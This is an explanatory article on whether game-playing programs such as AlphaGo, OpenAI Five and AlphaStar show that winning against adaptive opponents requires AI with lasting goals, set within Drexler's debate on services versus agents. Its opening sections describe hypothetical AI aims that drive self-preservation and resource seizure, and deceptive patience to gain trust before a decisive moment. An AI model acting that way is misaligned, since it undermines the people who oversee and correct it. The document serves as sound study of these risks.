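# Game-playing AI and whether winning against adaptive opponents requires persistent goals

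## What do game-playing programs have to do with the debate about AI agents?

Game-playing programs choose moves in games such as chess, Go or poker. Artificial intelligence researchers have used them as test cases for decades because games have fixed rules, clear scores and plenty of human experts to measure a machine against. Five of these programs drew particular attention between 2016 and 2022: AlphaGo (the board game Go), OpenAI Five (the team video game Dota 2), AlphaStar (the war game StarCraft II), Pluribus (poker) and Cicero (Diplomacy, a game of alliances and negotiation). All five beat strong human players who were trying to outwit them.

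Game-playing programs serve as evidence in a dispute about what kind of AI people will build. Some researchers expect the most capable systems to be agents that pursue their own aims indefinitely. Others think that systems doing limited tasks could provide everything such agents would. Conflict looks like the hardest case for the second view, because an enemy changes its behaviour to win. Machines have faced adapting opponents most often in games, where the results are also best documented.

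### Services and agents

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes the best-developed case for limited systems. Drexler proposes that people can get general capability from a large collection of AI services, including the service of building new services. He offers this as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as one general-purpose agent that keeps improving itself. A service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His favourite example is translation. A translation system takes in text and produces text, and it has no use for a plan about next year, however much it knows about chemistry or human motives. Drexler also lists beating Go masters as an existing service, along with steering cars and recognising faces.

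A service can still be an agent in the everyday sense. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler was inclined to use the word "agent" for any system that plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals, which includes self-driving cars. He contrasts services with open-ended agency, in which a system chooses and pursues aims over an unlimited period and range of actions, with no assigned task that ends.

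The contrast matters for safety because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues, almost any goal about the indefinite future gives a system reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and become more capable. Drexler accepts this but notes that the argument depends on the goal being about the indefinite future. A system whose task finishes soon gains nothing from such projects, which would take effort away from the task.

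A narrow subject doesn't make a task bounded. Drexler himself recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, from about 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. The bounds have to come from limits on time and resources, and a time limit works only if it is too short for seizing more resources to help. A program that has two hours to play and can only make chess moves is clearly bounded, but a system told to win a war by next year, by whatever means, may not be.

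### The objection from conflict

Drexler extends his argument to competition. He writes that military and economic rivalry "do not in themselves call for such agents", because the rivals need the service itself. In the talk, he deliberately chose military action as a challenging case and argued that battlefield tactics and strategic planning could both be bounded tasks, with human commanders choosing among the options. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued that agents would outcompete tools.

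Someone could accept all of Drexler's account of translation and still doubt that services would be enough against an adaptive opponent. Unlike a text being translated, an enemy looks for whatever the system cannot handle, and it can exploit any bound on a service, such as a time limit, a list of permitted actions or a fixed definition of winning. The enemy also remembers earlier engagements and can plan for later ones. It can lose a skirmish to learn how the other side responds, build up reserves between engagements, or behave well for a year so that it is trusted at the decisive moment. A system whose task ends with the current engagement has no reason to do any of this, and perhaps no reason to guard against it. Human commanders could do the long-term planning between tasks, but they are slow, and at some point they may understand the situation less well than the machine does. A side that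 accepts this handicap loses to one that doesn't. Conflict would then favour autonomous systems with lasting aims, even if everyone involved preferred services.

Parts of this argument appear in recent work on AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey, holds that tools evolve toward agency because real tasks require plans that change with circumstances. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argue that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more agentic and autonomous AI. This claim about incentives could be true even if agents are not the only systems that can beat an adapting opponent. Companies might build agents because they sell, and generals might buy them for fear of falling behind.

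The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler within weeks of the report, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone built a single superhuman general system. But he thought that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He saw the most difficulty with the system that assigns the work. To carry out and monitor complex plans, he thought, it would probably need arbitrarily long episodes, so its task would no longer be bounded in time. He gave the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company has little reason to keep that person, and it may well give the whole system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value.

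A general staff is an overseer of the kind Ngo described, though he was not writing about war. He also guessed Drexler's answer, that the overseer would itself be made of bounded services. In that case, they disagree about whether an overseer divided this way stays competitive, and defining "service" cannot settle that.

Other early readers looked for situations in which waiting for human approval would be ruinous, and suggested high-speed share trading and military AI. One of them proposed a useful test of Drexler's model: if developers find they have to give their systems broad goals to compete, something is wrong with it. Looking back in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

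### What a program learns when it learns to win

Most of the five systems relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numbers called rewards, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Training adjusts the policy, the rule or network that maps what the system observes to what it does. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five's policy as a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. It takes in the history of observations and gives a probability for each possible action.

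An episode is one complete run of the task, here a single match. When it ends, the situation resets, and the agent typically resets its internal state too, according to Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Murphy distinguishes episodic tasks from continual ones, in which the interaction could go on forever.

Training aims to raise the expected return, which is the total reward from the present moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) writes it out as:

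$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $G_t$ is the return at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that step, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the program gets 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, with no discount, the expected return is the probability of winning. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, however, a reward 100 steps away counts for only about 37 per cent of its full value. A Dota 2 match lasted roughly 20,000 steps for OpenAI Five, and over that many steps the same discount reduces the value of a win to almost zero. With $\gamma$ at 0.9999, the win still counts for about 13.5 per cent. Developers of programs that play long games therefore need a discount factor very close to 1 or extra rewards along the way. OpenAI's team did add rewards, such as for collecting resources.

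The sum includes nothing after step $T$. A program that deliberately loses today's match to make tomorrow's opponent careless gets no credit for winning tomorrow. It also gets no credit for hiding a strong opening until the final, or for staying in service after the tournament. It can still learn to sacrifice now for an advantage half an hour later, if both happen in the same match.

The formula goes with an assumption that *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states explicitly, which is that one episode does not affect how the environment behaves in the next. This is true of a board and its pieces but not of a human professional, who may come back with a new plan after losing the day before. The objection from conflict is strongest here, because the reset applies to the game and possibly to the program, but never to the human opponent.

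In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Berner and colleagues made OpenAI Five's training zero-sum by subtracting the opposing team's reward from the program's own. In a game of perfect information, such as Go, both players see the entire position. In a game of hidden information, each player knows something the others don't, such as the cards in their hand or the location of their troops.

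Self-play is training in which a program improves by playing copies or past versions of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80 per cent of its training games and older versions in the rest. This matters to the debate because the training opponent improves along with the program, so the final policy has already withstood many attempts to beat it, though these may not include the ones a person would think of. Programs such as AlphaGo also use search, which means examining possible continuations during play before choosing a move. Search is planning in the ordinary sense, but it extends no further than the end of the game.

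### The five systems

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo and AlphaStar. OpenAI built OpenAI Five, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University built Pluribus, and Facebook's parent company Meta built Cicero.

| System | Game | Players | Hidden information | Length of a match | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | 2 | None | About 150 moves | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1 (2016) |
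| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 10, in two teams | Most of the map | About 45 minutes | Beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 (2019) |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 2 | Most of the map | Minutes to about an hour | Reached Grandmaster, the top league, above 99.8% of ranked players (2019) |
| Pluribus | No-limit Texas hold'em poker | 6 | Opponents' cards | One hand, with up to four rounds of betting | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands (2019) |
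| Cicero | Diplomacy | 7 | Other players' private talks and unrevealed orders | A few hours online | Finished in the top tenth of players in an online league (2022) |

Cicero's result is weaker than the others. It placed in the top tenth of an online league, which is strong but not superhuman, since some people in the league played better. Diplomacy is also the game least like the rest. Its seven players compete for a fixed stock of territory, but any two of them can gain together at the expense of a third. This is possible in most real conflicts but not in Go.

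### Three questions that people run together

Arguments from these games, on both sides, tend to slide between three questions.

One question is whether the playing program has aims that reach beyond the match. The return formula gives a reason to doubt that it does, but not proof. Drexler warns against treating rewards as things the finished program wants, because the training system uses them to shape a policy, and the policy is a separate product. Whether the policy has aims, and what they are, depends partly on how one defines a goal.

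Adapting to an opponent is separate from having lasting aims. OpenAI Five's policy took in the history of the match, so it could respond at minute 40 to what the other team had been doing since minute 5. Berner and colleagues say that strong play in Dota 2 requires modelling the opponent's behaviour. Adapting from one match to the next would require either a memory that survives the reset or further training. Even then, a program could keep a file on every opponent it had ever met and use it only to win the current game, while a program with lasting aims could play every opponent in the same rigid way.

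Both persistence and adaptation are easy to find in the project around the program, which includes the engineers, the computers and the months of training. OpenAI's training run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. The team wanted to beat the best human players, kept changing the system until it could, and moved it to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG. A critic of Drexler can fairly say that the people involved held the lasting aims all along. Drexler can agree, since his model leaves long-term purposes with people and separates developing a system from running it.

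Their disagreement is then about the interval between updates, when the program plays and its developers can only watch. In Dota 2 that interval can be as short as 45 minutes, and the rules don't change during it. An opponent in a real conflict would try to lengthen the interval or do something decisive before it ended.

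## How did AlphaGo learn to beat the best Go players?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves to choose from and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program that tried every continuation would have to examine roughly 10<sup>360</sup> of them. Chess programs had long handled a smaller version of this problem by looking several moves ahead and scoring the position with a formula that experts had tuned, but nobody had found a good enough formula for Go. AlphaGo instead used neural networks to pick out a few moves worth examining and to estimate who was winning without playing the game out.

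### Learning from people, then from itself

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of AlphaGo to beat a professional. The team began by training a policy network, which takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games that strong players played online. On games it had not seen, it gave the highest probability to the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much simpler policy that predicted the expert's move only 24 per cent of the time but ran about 1,500 times faster.

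To train for winning rather than predicting experts' moves, the team copied the policy network and improved the copy through self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from learning tricks that worked only against the latest version. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. After a day of training, it beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of their games.

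The team trained the value network last. Given a board position, it outputs a number between −1 and +1, the expected result if the self-play policy plays both sides from there. A value of 0.2, for example, means a 60 per cent chance of winning. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same winner. They fixed this by generating about 30 million games of self-play and using only one position from each.

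### Searching with the networks

AlphaGo combines these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search, a kind of search that examines promising lines more often than poor ones. The search builds a tree of positions by running many simulations from the current one:

1. The simulation follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position at the tree's edge.
2. The policy network assigns a probability to each move available there.
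3. The program evaluates the position in two ways and averages them. One estimate comes from the value network. The other comes from a rollout, in which the fast policy plays the game to its end.
4. The result goes back up the path, where it updates each move's average value and its count of visits.

When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The visit count is more reliable than the average value because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

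The search also needs a rule for choosing which move to follow in the first step. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, uses almost the same rule as the original. At position $s$ it follows the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the move so far, $P$ is the move's probability from the policy network (the "prior"), $N$ is the number of visits to the move, and the sum is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits them.

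Suppose a position has two moves, A and B, and the search has run 100 simulations, with $c$ set to 1. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.20. Move B has a prior of 0.4, 20 visits and an average value of 0.10. The bonus for A is 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.07, so its total is 0.27. The bonus for B is 0.4 × 10 / 21, or about 0.19, so its total is 0.29. The next simulation therefore follows B, even though A has the higher average. If that simulation returns −0.32, the average for B falls to 0.08 and its total to about 0.26, and the search goes back to A. The search will try B again later, but if B's results stay poor, A will finish with far more visits and the program will play A.

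The search chooses the opponent's moves by the same rule as AlphaGo's, but from the opponent's side of the board. It has no model of Fan Hui or Lee Sedol in particular, so in effect it plans against a player who evaluates positions the way AlphaGo does. This works well against strong players because a plan that succeeds against the best reply the search can find will usually succeed against a worse one. AlphaGo is vulnerable to good replies that the policy network rates as very unlikely, because the search may hardly explore them.

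To the team's surprise, the network trained only on human games worked better inside the search than the self-play version, even though the self-play version was stronger on its own. This was presumably because people consider a wider range of moves. The 2016 program therefore still used the network trained on human games to suggest moves, and self-play contributed mainly through the value network.

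### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui, the European champion, played AlphaGo in October 2015 and lost all five formal games. He also played five informal games with much less time per move and won two. Five quick games are a small sample, but they suggest that a professional could still sometimes beat the program.

Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent, with 18 international titles. They played in Seoul in March 2016, and each player had two hours per game plus three 60-second overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, the running account by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2016).

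Two moves from the match became famous. In game 2, AlphaGo played move 37, which most professionals would not have considered. The move shows that AlphaGo's search could depart from the human habits in its policy network when it evaluated another move more highly. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading, according to the British Go Association's report *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. In game 4, Lee was behind when he found a brilliant move 78. AlphaGo responded with a mistake and lost the game.

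### Dropping the human games

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network that outputs both a policy and a value, and they removed the rollouts. The network started with random weights, so its first games were random.

Its training relies on the fact that searching usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. For every move of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. The visit counts gave a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, and the end of the game gave the result, $z$. Training then adjusted the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce

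$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the network when its value $v$ differs from the actual result. The second penalises it when its move probabilities $p$ differ from those the search produced, and the third keeps the weights small. If the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent but the search spends most of its visits there, training raises that probability. The next search starts from better estimates and finds even better moves, which give the next round of training a better target.

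After three hours, the program was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100 games to 0.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. This suggests that AlphaGo Zero had found a somewhat different way to play, and that imitating people had limited the earlier program. The developers still gave AlphaGo Zero the complete rules, which the search needs to compute the position after each move, and the training used the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected.

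The team then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it against the earlier versions, allowing five seconds per move. They used the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 per cent of games.

| Player | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
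| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network plays the move it gives the highest probability. Playing this way, it is rated close to the program that beat the European champion, so it had learned a great deal about Go in training. Adding search raises the rating by 2,130 points, which implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, although nobody can measure such odds directly. The original AlphaGo also depended on search. The full program running on one machine was rated 2,890, while its policy network alone was rated 1,517.

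Much of AlphaGo's strength comes from planning in response to the opponent's last move, and a bounded system can evidently do a lot of such planning.

### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo's reward is the same whether it wins by half a point or by fifty, so it maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. It chooses a move with a 95 per cent chance of winning by a single point over one with an 85 per cent chance of winning by 20.

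Late in games it was winning, AlphaGo would give up points for no visible reason, which puzzled commentators. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance (2022)* links one such "slack" move, in the second game against Lee, to the program's lack of preference for larger or faster wins. The paper shows the same thing in an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. That program's training gave no extra reward for winning sooner. In one position, every available move had a value above 0.99, and the program put more probability on a move that won a turn later than on one that won at once.

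AlphaGo was not available to outsiders, so *SAI (2019)* tested the pattern on Leela Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaGo Zero. The paper compared it with SAI, a Go program that can also aim for a high score. Two strong amateurs reviewed 20 wins by each program on a small board without being told which was which. They found no wasteful moves in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's, although Leela Zero had won more games overall.

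A program that ignores the margin of victory can play badly. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric (2019)* notes that slack moves occasionally lose a lead altogether. The problem is worse when the program is behind. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Kierulf (2016) described how AlphaGo, after falling behind in game 4, began making threats that Lee could easily refute and that only lost points. A human player in that position might keep the game close and wait for an error, but AlphaGo got no credit for a narrow loss.

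Rewarding points alone would not be a good fix. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go (2018)* points out that a small chance of an enormous win could then outweigh a near-certain win by half a point, which weakens play. KataGo, the program in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go (2019)*, keeps the reward for winning and adds a limited one for the score. In each case the developers decide what counts as success, and that shapes the style of play.

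### Beyond Go

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, changed the target from the probability of winning to the expected result, since chess and shogi allow draws. They also stopped using the symmetries of the Go board. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, though it examined about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The team used the same general algorithm for all three games but trained a separate copy for each.

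AlphaZero still needed the rules to search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model (2019)* introduced MuZero, which learns its own model of how a game unfolds and uses it to search, though the designers still chose the game and the reward. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at the board games and beat the previous best results on Atari video games.

### Between two matches

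Professionals quoted by Hassabis thought that Lee changed his approach between games, playing difficult moves in game 1 to unsettle AlphaGo and playing safe in game 2. One of them said that Lee made a few unusual moves near the end of game 3 to understand AlphaGo better. Lee won game 4 the next day. A single win cannot show that the probing helped, but AlphaGo could not have learned from its reward to probe an opponent in one game to help it win a later one, because the reward covered only one game at a time.

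AlphaGo reuses its earlier search within a game. It continues searching while the opponent is thinking, and after each move it keeps the part of the search tree that follows from that move and discards the rest. The tree has no further use once the game ends. The network's weights change only during training, not during play.

The program that faced Lee was nearly 600 Elo points stronger than the one that had faced Fan Hui five months earlier. DeepMind's team had enlarged the networks and retrained them on games AlphaGo played against itself. The program had no part in that decision. AlphaGo is a set of stored numbers that stays inactive until someone starts another game or round of training.

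## How did OpenAI Five and AlphaStar cope with long real-time games?

Dota 2 and StarCraft II look more like real conflict than Go does, because they don't stop while a player thinks, they hide most of the map, and a match takes thousands of decisions. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar searched ahead during play. Each network mapped its observations directly to actions, so anything that looked like foresight had to come from training.

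### Five copies of one network

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with special abilities who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Berner and colleagues had OpenAI Five choose an action 7.5 times a second from an average of 8,000 to 80,000 options, depending on the hero.

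Five copies of the same network, with identical weights, controlled the five heroes. They received nearly identical information, but each kept its own memory of the match. The copies pooled some of their observations but had no channel for coordinating a plan, so their teamwork also had to come from training.

OpenAI used a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected and less likely if they turn out worse. Besides choosing actions, the network estimates the reward still to come. Training compares this estimate with what happened after each action, and the difference is the action's advantage, $\hat{A}$. The method, Proximal Policy Optimization, then adjusts the weights to increase the average of

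$$\min\left(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\epsilon$ was 0.2. If an attack had a probability of 10 per cent and went well, training would raise that probability, but raising it above 12 per cent would add nothing to the formula's value. This limits how much one lucky attack can change the policy.

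A training match could take two hours, so the system learned from 34-second pieces instead of waiting for the end. At the end of each piece, it used the network's estimate of how the rest of the match would go. The network learns from the last piece of a match that certain positions lead to a win. Slightly earlier positions then gain value because they lead to those, and over many matches this effect spreads back towards the opening.

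As in AlphaGo's training, games against older versions kept the network from learning to beat only its latest version. The system chose older versions more often if they still beat the current one.

### Rewards along the way

Adding rewards for results short of victory is known as reward shaping. OpenAI Five's rewards included:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
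| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

The negative reward for a kill is a correction. Kills bring so much gold and experience that they would otherwise count for too much.

Individual rewards can make heroes compete with their own teammates. The team dealt with this through a setting called team spirit, $\tau$, which mixes a hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team's average $\bar{\rho}$:

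$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

If one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 1. With $\tau$ at 0.3, the first hero receives 3.8 and each of the others 0.3. With $\tau$ at 1, all five receive 1. Low values of $\tau$ worked better early in training, when each copy still had to learn what its own actions did, and OpenAI later raised it to 1.

Shaped rewards are an imperfect proxy for winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55 per cent against the unchanged version. The shaped reward had barely changed, which is probably why training had not produced the improvement.

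Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment with rewards only for winning and losing. The program learned much more slowly, but it eventually beat a hand-written bot consistently. Shaping therefore made training faster, but the experiment doesn't show that the program could have reached championship level without it.

Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor $\gamma$ using a horizon, $H = T/(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. During training, the team lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 14 minutes. A 2018 OpenAI post about an earlier stage of the project instead gives the half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its value. The half-life rose from 46 seconds to five minutes, compared with at most half a second in the paper that introduced the training method.

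When the team took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and trained it further with longer ones, its win rate rose up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished. But even with a 14-minute horizon, a win 45 minutes away counts for only about 4 per cent of its value, so in the opening the network must have learned mostly from nearer rewards that people had chosen.

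### The match against OG

OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning champions, OG, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with an unorthodox line-up meant to exploit weaknesses the players thought they had seen, including trouble with early ambushes. This worked briefly when, about five minutes into the first game, OG killed several heroes in quick succession and the network's estimate of its chance of winning dropped. At 18 minutes the program's heroes killed three of OG's in a row, and the estimate reached 95 per cent. An OG player told The Register (2019) that the team had expected to win by splitting up the program's heroes, but that the second game was "rough".

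The match used a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 heroes to choose from instead of 117 and no items that let one player control several units. OpenAI had dropped one hero, Lich, because a game update had changed his abilities. Irpan (2019), an AI researcher, objected that strategies learned with so few heroes might not carry over to the full game. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes was only about 20 per cent slower, but they measured this early in training, when the system played far below championship level.

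The restrictions also helped the program choose its line-up. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million possible pairs of teams, few enough for OpenAI to compute the network's estimated chance of winning with each. A separate program then used these estimates to find the best pick, assuming OG would make its best replies. After OG's first pick, the estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent.

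OG played both games in one day and had little time to learn between them. The following week, OpenAI opened the program to public online games, partly to see whether people could find a way to beat it repeatedly.

### AlphaStar's human beginnings

StarCraft II is usually a two-player game. Each player commands one of three races, gathers resources and builds an army. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed. AlphaStar had about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step.

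*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, explains why a program can't easily discover good StarCraft strategies by trial and error. A program that fights well with ground troops might do better with aircraft, but only after thousands of correct steps to build and use them. If it builds a few and handles them badly, it loses more often, so training makes it less likely to build aircraft.

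The team therefore first trained the network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22 per cent of players. This imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. The team then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no discount. They also penalised the network during this stage for departing from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player put up buildings. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without human data remained weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

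### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose a program starts out always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors and trains against its latest version. It learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, but after 300 rounds of training the program is as easy to beat as it was at the start.

StarCraft has similar cycles. Roughly, an early attack beats a player who has invested in the economy, early defences beat the attack, and a player who invests in the economy outgrows one who built early defences.

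One remedy is to train against all past versions equally. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture of versions then approaches one-third of each move, which no opponent can exploit. But many of the training games are then against opponents that the program already beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead chose each past opponent with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against it and $p$ is a positive number. If $p$ is 2 and the agent's win rates against three opponents are 90, 50 and 10 per cent, it plays them in about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of its games.

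The AlphaStar team built a league of training opponents based on this idea. The team later tested the league's main agents, one for each race, against people. In training, these agents played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league, with extra games against those they had trouble beating.

The main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. A main exploiter needed just one trick that worked, not general skill at StarCraft. Once it won more than 70 per cent of its games against all the main agents, or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league. The system then reset the exploiter to the imitation network so it could look for a new weakness. League exploiters trained against the whole league to find strategies that no member could handle.

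Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Among them, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 that included only main agents. In a smaller test, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

Training against the exploiters was partly like facing a determined enemy, because they adapted to AlphaStar's weaknesses and it had to adapt in turn. This all happened before AlphaStar played humans, and its weights did not change during those games.

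### Grandmaster rank and the speed dispute

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server. It reached Grandmaster with all three races, although the final ratings rest on only 30 new games per race. Anonymity kept opponents from preparing for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore doesn't measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly.

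StarCraft rewards speed as well as strategy, and critics questioned how much of AlphaStar's success came from speed. In December 2018 an earlier version won all ten games against two professionals. It had looser speed limits and did not have to move a camera around the map, as people do. A prototype that used a camera lost a follow-up game. Irpan noted that AlphaStar's success with one type of unit, the Stalker, seemed to need very precise control.

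For the Battle.net games, the team limited AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and made it use a camera view. It averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on the race, compared with 234 to 317 for human players. DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had played under "the same maps and conditions as human players". The paper is more careful and says that no notion of fairness in such matches is universally accepted. Action counts alone can't establish whether a match is fair, because a machine can place each action exactly. Dario Wünsch, a professional AlphaStar beat in 2018, judged the new limits fair and said that its control no longer felt superhuman, though he had also joined the project and is an author of the paper.

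If AlphaStar won mainly through precision, its victories are weaker evidence about strategy. They are still wins by a bounded system over adapting opponents, and in a real conflict no one is obliged to limit a machine's speed for fairness.

### A simpler recipe

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that did without most of these methods. In Generals.io, players move armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy's hidden base, and each turn lasts half a second. The agent learned without human games or shaped rewards, and it played only against its current self. It received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount, although its training games averaged about 730 turns.

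An untrained agent making random moves almost never finds the enemy base, so the team first placed the bases two to six steps apart and gradually moved them to the normal distance. They also deployed an average of the network's weights over roughly its last thousand rounds of training, which beat the latest weights by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that the average retains skills against older styles of play, which the latest version has begun to lose. If so, averaging provides some of the benefit of a league with less computation.

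Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, using the same fixed weights throughout. Shaped rewards sped up learning in a smaller experiment, but their lead shrank from about 150 Elo points after a day to about 90 after two.

Superhuman play in long games with hidden information therefore does not always require leagues or shaped rewards. However, Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, with one kind of army and no races. AlphaStar's team had also found that self-play alone produced strong agents that were more likely to lose to their own past versions.

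### Planning without a stored plan

Many researchers had expected long games to require a hierarchy, in which one part of a program sets subgoals and another carries them out. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar had one. AlphaStar came closest to having a plan in training, when its designers gave it a human strategy to follow, but it played on Battle.net without one.

Much of what looks like planning may be habit. A network can learn to collect gold early without representing the later battle, because doing so led to wins in millions of earlier games. Training adjusts the weights to favor actions with good long-term consequences, so the network doesn't have to work out those consequences during play.

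Habit explains less well how five heroes cross the map and arrive together at a tower. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for signs of such plans in the network's memory. They trained small extra networks to read the memory and predict events such as which buildings a hero would help destroy. The predictions were often right 30 to 90 seconds ahead, even though each training update traced errors back through only 2.1 seconds of play. In the first game against OG, the extra networks predicted attacks on towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, the predicted attack on a tower disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend it.

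This shows that the memory contained information about what would happen, but not necessarily a plan that caused it. The same method predicted when the enemy would destroy the program's own buildings, which the program had not planned. An observer can also guess from a team's position where it is heading. A stronger test would alter the memory and see whether the heroes went somewhere else.

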